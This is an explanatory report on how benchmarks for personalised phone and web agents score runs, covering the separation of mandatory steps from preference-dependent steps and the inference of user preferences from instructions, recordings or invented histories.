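# Evaluating personalised AI agents: mandatory steps, preference-dependent steps and how to score them

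## What a personalised agent benchmark tests

A personalised AI agent is a program that carries out tasks the way its user wants them done. It might order food, book a table or send money to a friend, usually by operating the same apps the user would. A benchmark for such agents is a fixed set of tasks and a method for scoring how well an agent performs them. Older benchmarks mostly spelled out every detail of a task, so the agent only had to follow instructions. Personalised benchmarks leave out some details and test whether the agent can fill them in as the user would.

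Those omissions make scoring difficult. Two people can give the same instruction and want different things, so a run that is right for one can be wrong for the other.

### The agent, the user and the record of a run

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent as an autonomous system that combines a large language model with external tools and works through a task step by step. At each step, the model selects an action based on the current state of its surroundings and whatever it has stored so far. On a phone, the state is mostly a screenshot and the actions are mostly touch inputs. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs on a simulated iPhone, allows seven actions: tap, type, swipe, go to the home screen, wait, stop, and ask the user a question.

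A task is an instruction plus the condition of the phone when the agent starts: the apps on it, their contents, the date and time. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowU-Bench*, start each task from a fixed snapshot of an emulated Android phone, which lets them repeat a test under the same conditions. The trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and screens in one attempt at a task. (Many papers call it a trajectory.)

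A personalised benchmark also needs a user. Real people's phone records are private and hard to collect, so recent benchmarks mostly use invented people. A user profile and an activity history describe each invented person. The user profile is a structured record of the person's preferences. Chen and colleagues wrote profiles for four people (a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother), covering details such as their habits, contacts and priorities. The researcher avoids peanuts, likes sugar-free cola and prefers one delivery app to another. The activity history is a dated log of what the person has done on the phone. One entry in the researcher's log records an evening order of Kung Pao chicken with a request for no peanuts.

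The agent gets the log but not the profile, so it has to work out the rule about peanuts from the orders. If it could read the profile, the test would mostly measure whether it can look up the answer.

An agent cannot find every detail it needs in the user's logs. Ning and colleagues give the example of "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can identify the restaurant from past reservations, but it has to ask what time the user wants to eat and how many people are coming. The benchmark therefore needs a simulated user, a language model that plays the person and answers the agent's questions. In iPrefBench, the simulated user answers from the hidden profile and, where the task needs it, from extra facts about the occasion. Ning and colleagues instruct it to answer only what the agent asks, because volunteering more would hide an agent's failure to notice what was missing.

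People can then mark the run, but a trace may contain hundreds of steps, and *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, gives the high cost of human marking as the reason many researchers have turned to LLM judges. An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether a run met a criterion. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares six ways of setting one up. In all six, the judge receives the instruction and some form of the trace, and returns a verdict of success or failure with its reasoning. One design supplies every screenshot, with red dots where the agent tapped, while another supplies only the last screen and a description of its elements. That may be enough to confirm that an order went through, but it will often not show how the agent found the restaurant.

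### Two people order dinner

In *PSPA-BENCH*, a benchmark for smartphone agents, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) use takeaway food to illustrate how people differ in the way they search and in what they eat. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that an agent told to "order me lunch" has to settle the app, the diet, the budget and the payment method from those three words.

Two imaginary users, Ana and Ben, each tell a phone agent "order me dinner". Ana always searches for a dish by name and keeps to a budget. Ben filters the restaurants by distance and avoids spicy food. A correct run for each looks roughly like this.

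| Part of the run | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Open a food-delivery app | Required | Required |
| Find a restaurant | Search for a dish by name | Filter the list by distance |
| Choose the food | Within her budget | Not spicy |
| Add it to the basket and place the order | Required | Required |

The top and bottom rows are fixed steps, which every user's version of the task requires. An agent that browses menus but never places the order has failed both users. The choice of food is a preference-determined step, because the acceptable options differ from user to user. A cheap, fiery curry is acceptable only for Ana, and an expensive, mild one only for Ben.

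The table leaves out variation that no user cares about. For example, the agent might open the basket by tapping either an icon at the top of the screen or a banner at the bottom. This choice is a free alternative, meaning that every option is acceptable to every user.

For an agent in general, Xu and colleagues write the feedback on a trace τ as R(τ), a function of the trace alone. For a personalised agent they write Rᵤ(τ), where u is the user, so the same trace can earn different scores for different users. A benchmark that has only R cannot represent the difference between Ana's dinner and Ben's.

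### Three ways to score a run

The oldest of the usual methods for evaluating phone agents compares the trace with a reference path, a single recorded action sequence. *Android in the Wild* (2023), an early dataset of phone demonstrations, introduced a version called action matching, in which software checks each action against the recorded one. To allow for imprecise aim, the software enlarges each screen element's box to 240% of its size and counts two taps as equal if they land in the same enlarged box. The partial score is the number of correct actions divided by the length of the episode, and the complete score requires every action to match.

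Action matching is easy to run and repeatable because it needs no working phone, but it assumes that a task has one correct sequence of actions. That assumption was already doubtful in the same 2023 work, where human checkers typically gave higher scores than complete matching did because they accepted other valid actions. *MobiBench* (2025) later found an average of 2.95 valid actions at each step of a phone task. If we round that to three and assume the choices are independent, a five-step task has 3⁵ = 243 correct sequences, only one of which is the reference path.

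Scoring by final state checks the result of an agent's actions, not the steps it took. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) used this method for customer-service agents working for a shop and an airline. To pass, an agent had to leave the company's database identical to the single correct version at the end of the conversation, and it had to have told the customer certain facts. The method allows any number of correct paths, but this version assumes that only one outcome is correct.

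To make that assumption true, Yao and colleagues wrote the simulated customer's instructions so that only one outcome was possible. They explain that if the instructions do not name a payment method, the simulated customer may give different answers on different attempts, so the final database can differ even when the agent has done nothing wrong. To find such ambiguities, they ran each shop task more than 40 times and examined the tasks that agents rarely or never completed. This precaution suits a benchmark about following a company's rules, but it cannot be used as freely in a personalised benchmark, because the missing payment method may be what the agent is supposed to work out.

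Yao and colleagues acknowledge a second limit of final-state scoring. An agent could return a customer's purchase without asking for confirmation, which violates company policy, and still pass.

Scoring against a list of criteria allows for several correct outcomes as well as several correct paths. *VitaBench* (2025), which covers food delivery, restaurants and travel, adopted it partly because its tasks have several valid solutions. It breaks each task into small separate requirements, such as "restaurant within 500m" or "user only eats vegetarian food", and a language model records which ones the run satisfied. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) ties the requirements more closely to a particular user's preferences and adds a separate check on whether the final decision fits them. Ning and colleagues divide their list into completion criteria and personalisation criteria. A completion criterion checks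 that the agent carried out a required operation, such as making a reservation, whatever the user's preferences. A personalisation criterion checks that a user-dependent choice, such as the restaurant, matches what this user wanted. The division let them show that current agents are much better at the operations than at the choices.

A list of criteria can allow one acceptable run or thousands. Using one assumes that the designer has listed everything that matters to this user and nothing that doesn't. This seems to me the hardest of the three assumptions to check, because the results don't show when a criterion is missing.

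In practice, benchmarks mix these methods. Chen and colleagues use fixed rules for facts that software can verify, such as whether an order exists, and an LLM judge for whether the result suits the user. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) reports that phone benchmarks have broadly moved from matching a reference path to checking the final state, and then to checking intermediate milestones. It warns that milestone checks reveal little about failures between milestones.

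### Why one correct run is not enough

An agent can carry out "Order me dinner" correctly in many ways, for two reasons. Several ways of doing a step may be equally good, as with the two routes to the basket. Or one way may be right for this user and wrong for another, as with the curry. Both kinds of departure from the reference path look the same in a trace, but a scorer should ignore the first and penalise the second.

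Designers have handled tasks with several equally good routes by recording more of those routes. *ColorBench* (2025), for example, represents a task as a graph of phone screens linked by actions, so that several routes can count as solutions. This removes the penalty for harmless variation, but it doesn't by itself show which route or result Ben would want. Nie and colleagues' graph of task steps therefore also marks the steps that depend on preference.

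Evidence from real phones shows how easily the two reasons can be confused. For *FingerTip 20K*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 21,437 recordings from 95 people using their own phones over about a month. They grouped the users by age and sampled one recording from each of 40 kinds of task. They then compared each recording with the closest matching task by the same user, by another user in the same group and by a user in a different group. They measured Levenshtein similarity, which depends on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions it takes to turn one sequence into another. Sequences from different groups were markedly less alike, and Yang and colleagues conclude that preferences about action sequences exist and can be measured.

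The difference between people is good evidence against a single reference path for everyone, but weaker evidence of preference. Someone may always reach the search page through the same menu out of habit and not mind if an agent takes another route. The participants also had a wide range of phones and Android versions, which could explain some of the variation. Yang and colleagues note that more than one path can carry out an instruction, although they also want the agent's actions to resemble the user's.

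### What a designer has to decide

Suppose Ben's agent opens the delivery app, types "noodle soup" into the search box, picks a mild one from a restaurant 600 metres away and places the order. Ben would have filtered by distance instead of searching for a dish by name.

The same dinner order can pass or fail depending on the scoring method. If the agent is compared with a reference path recorded from Ben, it is marked wrong at the search step. A final-state check passes it if the designer accepts any mild dish from a nearby restaurant, but fails it if the stored answer is Ben's regular order from a different restaurant. If the agent is scored on a list of criteria, the result depends on whether the list includes "the restaurant is nearby" or "the agent used the distance filter".

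The designer therefore has to decide what Ben's preference is about before the score can be meaningful. If he filters by distance only because he wants his food quickly, any search method is acceptable and the 600 metres are what count. If he wants to see everything nearby before choosing, the filter itself matters. The designer needs evidence for either reading, and has to decide whether the agent can find it in the activity history or must ask Ben.

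Benchmark designers also have to decide how much each mistake should lower the score. Under all-or-nothing scoring, an agent that brings Ben a mild soup by the wrong route can score zero, the same as an agent that never places the order.

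## Deciding which steps are mandatory and which depend on the user

Before scoring Ben's dinner order, a designer has to work out which steps every user needs and which depend on Ben. Nie and colleagues published a method for this alongside PSPA-Bench, with enough of their working materials to try it on a restaurant search. The method is a good starting point, but their materials use "flexible" in two ways, which changes what the benchmark's personalisation score measures.

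### The task decomposition graph

Nie and colleagues represent each task as a task decomposition graph. Each node is a minimal action, such as opening the search page, and each arrow shows that one step depends on another. The arrows never form a loop, and any route from a start to an end is a valid way to complete the task. If one route uses keyword search and another uses filters, an agent can take either without losing marks.

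They write the graph as G = (U, E), where U is the set of nodes and E is the set of arrows, or edges. They divide U into fixed nodes, which are the same for every user (such as launching the app), and flexible nodes, which depend on preference (such as selecting a preferred category).

*CRAB* (2024), a benchmark for agents that work across more than one environment, had already scored agents against a graph, checking the mandatory steps while allowing different routes. Its nodes are checkpoints, each with a function that tests whether the agent has reached a certain state. For Ben's order, a checkpoint might be that the basket contains a mild dish, however the dish got there. PSPA-Bench's nodes are actions, so the designer has to think of the different ways an agent could reach that state.

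Domain experts draw PSPA-Bench's graphs by hand, which Nie and colleagues list as a limitation because the experts may not cover every variation that comes up in real use.

### From graph to instruction

Nie and colleagues also use the same graph to word the tasks. They build a template from the fixed nodes, kept in order, and turn the flexible nodes into slots. Each slot has a type, such as a price range, and a set of permitted values. In their shopping example, the agent has to launch the app, search for a product category within a price range and add the top result to the cart. They fill the category and price range slots by sampling from an invented user's preferences.

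This let them produce 12,855 instructions without collecting large logs from real people. The instructions cover 100 invented users, 22 apps and 10 everyday scenarios, including shopping, dining and travel.

The templates vary in complexity, which depends on the number of steps, and in clarity, which is how explicitly the instruction states what the user wants. The simplest dining tasks only require searching for restaurants of a certain cuisine and price. Harder ones add opening a restaurant's details page, and then viewing its recommended dishes. A high-clarity instruction is a full sentence, while a low-clarity one may contain only an app's name, a cuisine and a price range.

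The dining instructions get shorter at lower clarity but still state the user's preferences. All 27 templates, including the tersest, give the app, the cuisine and the price range, so the agent never has to work out from Ben's past orders what kind of food he likes.

### The dining checklist

To score a run, Nie and colleagues convert the graph into a written checklist, and an LLM judge marks each step complete or incomplete. Their dining checklist looks like this.

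| Step | What the agent does | Published label |
|---|---|---|
| Open App | Opens the app's main page | Flexible |
| Enter Search Page | Opens the search interface | Fixed |
| Set Conditions, Path A | Searches for a restaurant by keyword | Flexible |
| Set Conditions, Path B | Searches by restaurant type or name, then sets filters such as price or distance | Flexible (both steps) |
| Select Restaurant | Picks a restaurant from the results | Flexible |
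| Enter Main Page of Restaurant | Opens the restaurant's page | Fixed |
| Check Recommended Dishes | Looks at the dishes the restaurant recommends | Fixed |

The agent needs only one of the two paths for Set Conditions. The task ends at the recommended dishes, so the agent doesn't order any food. Each step after Open App depends on an earlier one, and the judge's instructions include a strict rule that a step is incomplete if its prerequisite is incomplete.

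The flexible steps don't match the slots in the templates. The template has slots for the app, the cuisine and the price range, but none for Select Restaurant, which is a flexible step. It therefore doesn't indicate which of the matching restaurants the user would pick.

### Two meanings of "flexible"

Nie and colleagues define a flexible step in the main text as one that depends on the user's preferences. In the appendix and in the prompt for turning a graph into a checklist, they also call a step flexible if it has several valid forms. This wider definition gives the same label to steps that depend on the user's preferences and steps where any valid form is acceptable.

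Open App is the clearest example of the problem. The main text uses it as its example of a fixed step, but the dining and navigation checklists both label it "flexible". Once the instruction names the app, the agent only has to open that app, so the label isn't justified by the fact that people prefer different apps or that the dining templates have a slot for the app.

Labelling a step as fixed or flexible affects PSPA-Bench's personalisation score, the P-process ratio, which is the share of flexible steps that the agent completed. If we count only the steps on the route, Path A has three flexible steps: Open App, Set Search Conditions and Select Restaurant. An agent that opens the app but fails at the other two scores 1/3 for personalisation. If Open App were labelled fixed, the same agent would score 0/2.

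Suppose a route has n steps that really depend on the user, and an agent opens the app and completes k of them. If opening the app is also counted as a user-dependent step, the agent scores (k + 1)/(n + 1) instead of k/n. This raises every score below 100% and narrows the gap between two such agents, by a third when n is 2.

The extra point can also make agents' scores differ for reasons unrelated to personalisation. *MobiBench* found that small models trained for phone use fail disproportionately at opening the app and at declaring the task finished. Leaving those two actions out of the scoring raised the success rate of one such model, GUI-Owl 7B, from 0% to 36.22%. On the dining checklist, two agents could both make no correct choices for Ben and still differ by a third in their personalisation scores, because only one opened the app.

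A more basic problem with the score is that the judge may not receive the user's preferences. Its published prompt has places for the screenshots and the checklist but not for preferences, and the dining checklist does not include a preferred cuisine or price. Unless the working checklist includes such values, the judge could mark Select Restaurant as complete whichever restaurant the agent picks.

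### A test based on acceptable actions

A cleaner way to sort the steps is to ask which actions would be acceptable at each point and whether that depends on the user. The test below is this report's own proposal and isn't taken from any of the benchmarks.

Let A(s, u) be the set of acceptable actions in state s for user u. The state includes the instruction, the condition of the phone and everything the agent has done so far. Two taps on the same button count as one action.

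- A step is fixed if A contains the same single action for every user.
- It is a free alternative if A contains several actions and they are the same for every user.
- It is preference-determined if A differs from user to user.

*SmartAgent*, by Zhang, Gao and colleagues, is a precedent for part of this. It describes the actions of earlier agents as depending only on the task goal, and those of a personalised agent as depending on both the goal and the user's preference. It also treats several valid paths as an indicator of preference. I would not draw that inference, because some of those paths may be free alternatives. Under the test, a step depends on preference only if the acceptable set changes with the user.

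This comparison works only if the state stays the same while the user changes. Apps show different people different content, so the right tap for Ana can differ from the right tap for Ben even when they want the same thing. Park, Shim and Gong (2026) measured this effect in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* by filling the same apps with content suited to different users and giving agents matched tasks in each version. All six agents did about 7 to 15 percentage points worse on the parts of a task where the screen depended on the user. One of them, MAI-UI, succeeded on 53.4% of tasks overall but succeeded for every user on only 25.8% of the task types.

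These failures can occur even when every user wants the same item, so a difference in the correct tap does not by itself show a difference in preference. To check for one, a designer can imagine that Ben has borrowed Ana's phone and ask whether, with the same screen and instruction, he would accept different actions from those she would accept.

The instruction also has to stay the same, which greatly affects the dining checklist. The table below applies the test to two instructions. One names the app, cuisine and price range, as PSPA-Bench's templates do. The other is "find me a restaurant and show me its recommended dishes". In both examples, the phone has two delivery apps, each with one search button, and users care about the results of a search but not how the agent does it.

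| Step | Published label | Detailed instruction | Vague instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open App | Flexible | Fixed | Preference-determined |
| Enter Search Page | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Set Conditions: keyword or filters | Flexible | Free alternative | Free alternative |
| Set Conditions: cuisine and price | Flexible | Fixed | Preference-determined |
| Select Restaurant | Flexible | Preference-determined | Preference-determined |
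| Enter Main Page of Restaurant | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Check Recommended Dishes | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

With the detailed instruction, only Select Restaurant, the flexible step that has no slot, still depends on the user. If users would be happy with any restaurant that matches the cuisine and price, this step becomes a free alternative too. Nothing in the run would then depend on who the user is, even though the instruction came from a user's preferences.

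Set Conditions has two rows because how to search and what to search for are separate matters. If the distance filter matters to Ben, the search method is preference-determined too.

The table also shows that a step can be both mandatory and dependent on the user. Everyone who wants dinner has to choose a restaurant, but which restaurants are acceptable varies from user to user. A designer therefore needs both a completion criterion and a personalisation criterion for that step.

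### Harder cases

The choice of app depends partly on which apps are on the phone. If Ana has only one delivery app, opening it is a fixed step. If she has two and always uses the same one, A contains one action for her. If Ben has the same two apps and no preference, A contains both actions for him. The step is still preference-determined because the two users' sets differ, but either app is correct for Ben. A scorer that compares the agent's choice with the app Ben used last time would wrongly penalise the agent for opening the other one.

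The payment step is also fixed if the user has one saved card, but it may depend on their preferences if they have two. Every user would have to avoid an expired card, so the expiry date is part of the state, not a preference.

A confirmation screen is harder to classify, because the correct action may be to do nothing. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 350 tasks on commercial Android apps, includes negative constraints for such cases, which forbid actions such as making a payment that the user asked only to preview. It keeps these constraints separate from operational obligations, which the agent must meet whatever route it takes.

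Suppose Ana's agent has reached the final payment screen. If she said "order me dinner", it should place the order. If she said "show me what dinner would cost", it should stop. The instruction determines the correct action, and another user, Ben, would expect the same in each case, so the step is mandatory both times. It becomes preference-dependent if Ana wants to approve every payment and Ben would find that annoying. The personalisation score should exclude requirements that hold whatever the user prefers.

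Other steps matter only to certain users. At checkout, KnowU-Bench's peanut-avoiding researcher may need to add a note, while most people would go straight to payment. A single graph for all users could easily omit the note or require it of everyone.

Working out the contents of A takes a lot of labour. *MobiBench* offers a practical method for finding free alternatives. Two language models propose actions that could advance the task from a given screen. Human annotators then add missing actions and remove bad ones, and a majority vote among three annotators decides the final set. To adapt this method for preferences, a designer could give the annotators a user profile, then repeat the process with another user's profile. If the two sets differ, the step is preference-determined.

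The adapted version would require a lot of annotation, because MobiBench has 4,173 screenshots and repeating the work for 100 users would mean more than 400,000 sets of actions. But a few users with sharply different tastes would probably reveal most of the steps that depend on preference. Annotators would also have to judge what a stranger would accept, and a majority vote could discard an unusual preference that the user really has.

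### What a hand-drawn graph can miss

The dining checklist doesn't fully account for Ben's habits. Suppose his agent opens the search page and filters the restaurants by distance without entering a type of food. Path B includes a distance filter, but only after the agent has searched by restaurant type or name. Under the strict rule about prerequisites, the filter step counts as incomplete, and so do all the steps after it. The agent could find the restaurant Ben wanted and still get credit only for opening the app and the search page, with its whole personalisation score coming from Open App.

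Nie and colleagues found some errors of this kind when they compared the judge with human annotators on 100 traces. The two disagreed in 7% of cases, and valid routes missing from the checklist accounted for 31% of those disagreements, or about 2% of all judgements. The true figure could be higher, because the annotators worked from the same checklist and may have overlooked some of the same routes.

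Tests that omit valid ways to complete a task mostly score agents too low. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) examined the automatic test scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark for agents that operate computers. A manual audit found that the scripts had failed some successful runs, partly because tasks could be completed in several ways, but found no unsuccessful runs that the scripts had passed. In one case, the agent completed the task with shell commands instead of the graphical interface. Errors like this most affect agents that find unusual solutions.

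Evaluators can build a graph from recorded runs instead of drawing it from scratch. *ElderBench* (2026), a phone benchmark for agents that assist older adults, collects several human demonstrations of each task and merges the screens that match. Human actions become the arrows between screens, and an agent's action is valid only if it matches an arrow leading out of the current screen. Merging can create routes that nobody demonstrated in full, such as the start of one person's run followed by the end of another's. *SMAN-Bench* also uses recordings, matching templates with slots to routes in an existing collection of phone screens.

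Both approaches depend less on an expert's imagination, but the graph still omits any route missing from the recordings. Somebody also has to find out which of the recorded routes Ben would accept.

Graphs also go out of date. PSPA-Bench runs on physical phones with third-party apps, whose developers can change them at any time. If a delivery app moved its search box to the home screen, Enter Search Page would no longer be a separate step, but the checklist would still require it. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that 47% of the web tasks it reviewed were invalid or had outdated reference paths, which suggests that this problem is common on the web. Phone apps may change at a different rate.

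Repairing a benchmark can introduce new errors. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) describes how different groups updated an ageing web benchmark. One group excluded 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult. Another changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which made the task easier. In a personalised benchmark, an edit like that could also mean the task no longer reflects the user's preference. If Ben wants a restaurant within 500 metres and a maintainer relaxes the limit to a kilometre, an agent could pass by choosing a restaurant that is too far away for him.

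Some steps become mandatory only after an earlier choice. In PSPA-Bench's navigation checklist, the agent can search for a destination directly or open the route-planning interface and enter it there. The checklist labels opening the interface "fixed", although an agent that searches directly never needs to do it. A designer can catch this mistake by deleting the step and checking whether any path from start to end remains. If one does, the step is mandatory only on the path that includes it.

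The same checklist has a step for setting a waypoint (a stop along the way), and the final step, checking the route, depends on it. This works if every navigation instruction includes a stop. But if a user wants to drive straight home, the agent would have to add an unwanted stop or leave the final step incomplete.

Agents perform poorly on branching tasks even when no personal preferences are involved. *DAC-Bench* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on phone tasks that included conditional and nested branches. On average, the agents' branch decisions were correct 38% of the time. If the graph gives the wrong requirements for a branch, a designer can't tell whether a low score comes from a bad decision by the agent or an error in the checklist.

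The acceptable-action test can handle these cases because the state includes what the agent has already done. If Ana's agent picks a restaurant that offers only collection, it has to choose a collection time, which Ben's delivery order never requires. Whether Ana would accept collection depends on her preferences, but any order from that restaurant needs a collection time. The designer has to label the step separately for each earlier choice that could affect it, which takes more work than giving it one label for the whole task.

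## Establishing what the user would have wanted

At a preference-determined step, Ana and Ben would accept different options. To score Ben's run, a designer has to know which options he would accept. The step's expected value is the option or options he would accept. Benchmarks take it from the wording of the instruction, recordings of real people, or a history written for an invented person.

### Values stated in the instruction

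Like its dining templates, PSPA-Bench's shopping templates state what the user wants. They specify the app, brand, product category and price range, and nothing in the user's history could override these details.

The drawback is that the agent doesn't need to know anything about the user, so PSPA-Bench's score for flexible steps largely measures whether the agent follows stated details.

The same problem affects its test of long-term learning, in which Nie and colleagues compare agents' scores with and without earlier practice on similar tasks. Mobile-Agent E, which saves shortcuts from past runs, scored 3.68 percentage points higher with practice on flexible steps at medium complexity. The instructions still stated the user's preferences, so the agent may have improved by learning how the apps work rather than what the user prefers.

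The invented user's preferences matter earlier, when the software decides what the instruction will ask for. Nie and colleagues give each user long-term preferences, such as organic snacks, and short-term ones, such as Halloween costumes. The long-term weight on day t grows quickly at first and then more slowly:

w_long(t) = min{W_max, b + (1 − b) × ln(1 + τ) / ln(1 + C)}

Here b is a base weight, W_max is a cap and C is the length of the preference's cycle in days. τ is the number of days since the user last satisfied the preference, and it goes back to zero every C days. The short-term weight rises and falls as a sine wave with its own cycle length D and starting point φ:

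w_short(t) = w_min + (w_max − w_min) × (sin(2πt/D + φ) + 1) / 2

The chance of drawing on a long-term preference is its share of the total, P_long = w_long / (w_long + w_short).

Suppose Ben's long-term preference is noodle soup, with b = 0.2, no effective cap (W_max = 1) and a seven-day cycle. He last had it on day 10, and today is day 13. His short-term preference is barbecue, with a weight that moves between 0.1 and 0.5 over 12 days, and φ = 0.

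- w_long = 0.2 + 0.8 × ln 4 / ln 8 ≈ 0.73
- w_short = 0.1 + 0.4 × (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.40
- P_long = 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.40) ≈ 0.65

An instruction generated today would be for noodle soup with 65% probability and for barbecue with 35%. By day 16 the chance of noodle soup is 67%. On day 17 it drops to 33% because τ returns to zero after seven days, even though Ben still hasn't had any noodle soup. Nie and colleagues explain the reset as a need being released once the user has satisfied it, but their formula also resets τ when the need hasn't been satisfied.

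To check the results, annotators compared sets of ten instructions for each of 100 invented users, without knowing which method produced each set. They judged the instructions on realism and fit with the user's situation. They preferred instructions based on changing preferences to those based on a fixed profile in 72.5% of comparisons, and to those based on random preferences in 81.3%. They preferred the fixed profile to random preferences in only 59.6%.

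This is reasonable evidence that the instructions resemble requests a person might make. Part of the advantage over the fixed profile may come from variety, since ten requests from an unchanging profile can look repetitive. The comparison can't show that the instructions match what anyone wanted, because the users don't exist. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic personas may miss the complexity and inconsistency of real people.

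### Values taken from real behaviour

Recordings of real people avoid that problem. For FingerTip 20K, Yang and colleagues asked their 95 participants to open an app whenever they had a real use for their phone. They wrote one sentence about what they wanted to do, selected the type of place they were in, and then did the task while the app recorded the screens and their actions. Each participant could upload up to 12 recordings a day for a month. All lived in mainland China, and their average age was 25.9.

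This method records the person's goal before they act, which an ordinary phone log does not. But it doesn't record why they chose one route or product over another.

In the benchmark's test of personalised execution, the agent receives the written goal and the user's actions on a similar past task. Yang and colleagues measure how similar the agent's action sequence is to the user's, then divide this by its similarity to a sequence from someone in a different age group. If the similarity is 60 to the user and 50 to the other person, the agent scores 1.2. All 11 agents tested without extra training scored between 0.92 and 1.12, which suggests that they mostly did the task in a generic way.

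The expected value here is whatever the user did on one occasion, including any mistakes. Yang and colleagues removed poor recordings but deliberately kept minor noise, such as typos and accidental taps on adverts, because agents have to cope with it in real life. Keeping this noise is sensible for training, but when the recordings serve as the answer key, an agent can lose marks for not tapping an advert that Ben tapped by accident.

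Because their users were real people rather than invented ones, Yang and colleagues could also check the similarity scores against the users' own opinions. The people behind 200 recordings gave attempts by four agents a rating out of 5 for how well each reflected their habits and preferences. The agents' average ratings followed the same order as their similarity scores, from 2.42 for an agent with a similarity score of 0.95 to 3.35 for one with a score of 1.21. Four averages are limited evidence, and the users apparently saw their own recording next to the attempts, which may have encouraged them to reward resemblance.

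### From repeated actions to a labelled preference

Most of what people do on their phones is not a lasting preference. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersonalAlign*, tried to find the part that is, using the FingerTip recordings to build a benchmark called AndroidIntent. (They describe the source as 91 users over two months, which doesn't match Yang and colleagues' figures.)

Lyu and colleagues put each user's recordings in date order, treated the first 80% as history and looked for preferences in the rest. For each later request, software found the most similar past requests and measured how similar they were on average and how widely they were scattered across times of day and types of place. The combined scores formed three overlapping groups, which the researchers interpret as one-off "moments", preferences, and routines regular enough for an agent to suggest unprompted.

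The paper's printed formula seems to contain an error. It adds scatter to similarity, so a request Ben makes at random hours would score higher than an otherwise identical one he makes at seven every evening. The paper describes low scatter as the sign of a stable habit, so the formula should presumably subtract scatter.

The software only produced candidates, which annotators compared with the user's history and could relabel. Other annotators cross-checked the results. A language model then wrote vaguer versions of the request that left out possible preferences, and the annotators chose the one that best matched what the user probably meant. The process produced 775 labelled preferences and 215 routines, though one-off moments still made up the largest share for most users.

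When a request omits a detail, the expected value for that detail is what the user did in the original recording. GPT-5.1 got 26.4% of steps right with the full request and 20.3% with the vague one. But the annotators were not the users, so the label "preference" is someone else's interpretation of a pattern.

### Why a past action is not proof of a preference

If Ben ordered noodle soup last Tuesday, we can normally conclude that noodle soup was acceptable to him that evening, but not that pizza was unacceptable. A recorded choice identifies one member of the acceptable set A(s, u), but not which other options belong to it. It may not even do that, because Ben might have ordered for a friend or settled for the only restaurant still open.

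Repeated choices are better evidence of a preference than a single choice, but how much better depends on what else was available. Suppose Ben's last ten dinners were all mild. If half the dishes on offer were spicy and he didn't care either way, the chance of ten mild dinners in a row would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so the streak would be strong evidence that he avoids spice. If only one dish in ten was spicy, the chance would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the same streak would be very weak evidence.

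An activity history usually lists what someone bought but not the options they passed over, so the designer may have to reconstruct those options. Refusals are more informative than purchases. In the invented history that Ning and colleagues use for iPrefBench, one grocery order includes ice cream cones marked "no replacement". The note shows that the user would accept no substitute, which ordinary orders might not reveal, however many there were.

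Another part of FingerTip 20K shows that a user's history can be a weak guide to what they want now. Agents had to guess what a user wanted to do without being given an instruction, using only the time, the type of place, the user's profile and up to 20 earlier goals. The best general-purpose model was right 12.8% of the time, and human annotators were right 30.3% of the time on a sample of the same test.

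Guessing a user's whole goal is much harder than filling in one missing detail, but the benchmark's treatment of goals would also suit missing details. In a follow-up experiment, Yang and colleagues represented a user's goals in each hour of the day as a probability distribution. Between noon and one, for example, a user might have a 35% chance of ordering a hamburger and a 22% chance of playing music. A single expected value would be falsely precise for such a user. GPT-4.1 was right 7.2% of the time with a single guess, and one of its top three guesses was right 11.1% of the time.

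### Values written into an invented history

A designer who invents the user can decide what the user prefers. The hard part is then writing a history from which an agent can infer those preferences.

To establish what users would have wanted from agents that use websites, Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPTARENA*, invented ten personas, each with a preference in the same 12 categories, such as diet, means of transport and how to sort products. To create each persona's history, they gave a language model instructions that stated the preference. One example stated a preference for driving, then asked how long a journey takes. They recorded 120 sessions, one for each preference of each persona.

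They then wrote 480 test tasks that left the preferences out. Half depend on one preference and half on two. In one task, the user asks how long it would take to reach a park in Bedford, and the agent has to work out that the user lives in Lawrence County, Indiana, and travels on foot. Reviewers checked that each task was ambiguous without the history and had one well-defined answer once the agent had inferred the missing preferences.

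Shin and colleagues tested these answers in ways that other designers could copy. They showed 60 of the recorded sessions to two outside annotators, who identified the intended preference 85.83% of the time on average. The sessions therefore usually contain enough evidence for a person to identify the preference, but the annotators missed it about one time in seven.

They also gave agents the history of a different user with strongly conflicting preferences. Gemini-3-Pro's success rate fell from 15.62% to 7.50%, about the same as its 7.71% with no history. When they told it the relevant preference directly, it succeeded on 82.92% of tasks. Most of the tasks are evidently solvable, and the right answer depends on whose history the agent reads.

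None of this shows that the histories would justify the same conclusions about a real person. Each persona has only one session per preference. If Ben were real and had looked up a walking route once, nobody would infer that he always walks, and Lyu and colleagues' method would probably class the search as a one-off. In AdaptArena the inference is correct by design. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their histories may lack the ambiguity, inconsistency and sparsity of real ones.

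### Details the agent can infer and details it must ask about

iPrefBench has a single invented user, Jordan Avery, but a much richer history of 3,051 events. Ning and colleagues label every detail that an instruction omits as either inferable or ask-only. An inferable detail is one that the activity history is sufficient to settle, through a dominant pattern or an explicit fact. An ask-only detail is one that only the user can supply, usually because it concerns the present occasion. In the request to book "my usual restaurant", only the restaurant is inferable.

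Coding agents drafted 188 tasks. Eight human reviewers then checked where the answer to each omitted detail would come from, and two more people carried out the tasks on the simulated phone. The final benchmark has 130 tasks, of which 76 contain at least one ask-only detail. In 35 tasks, some of the evidence is in a different app from the one where the agent needs it. Each of the 92 entries in the hidden user profile points to the events that support it, so anyone can check the evidence.

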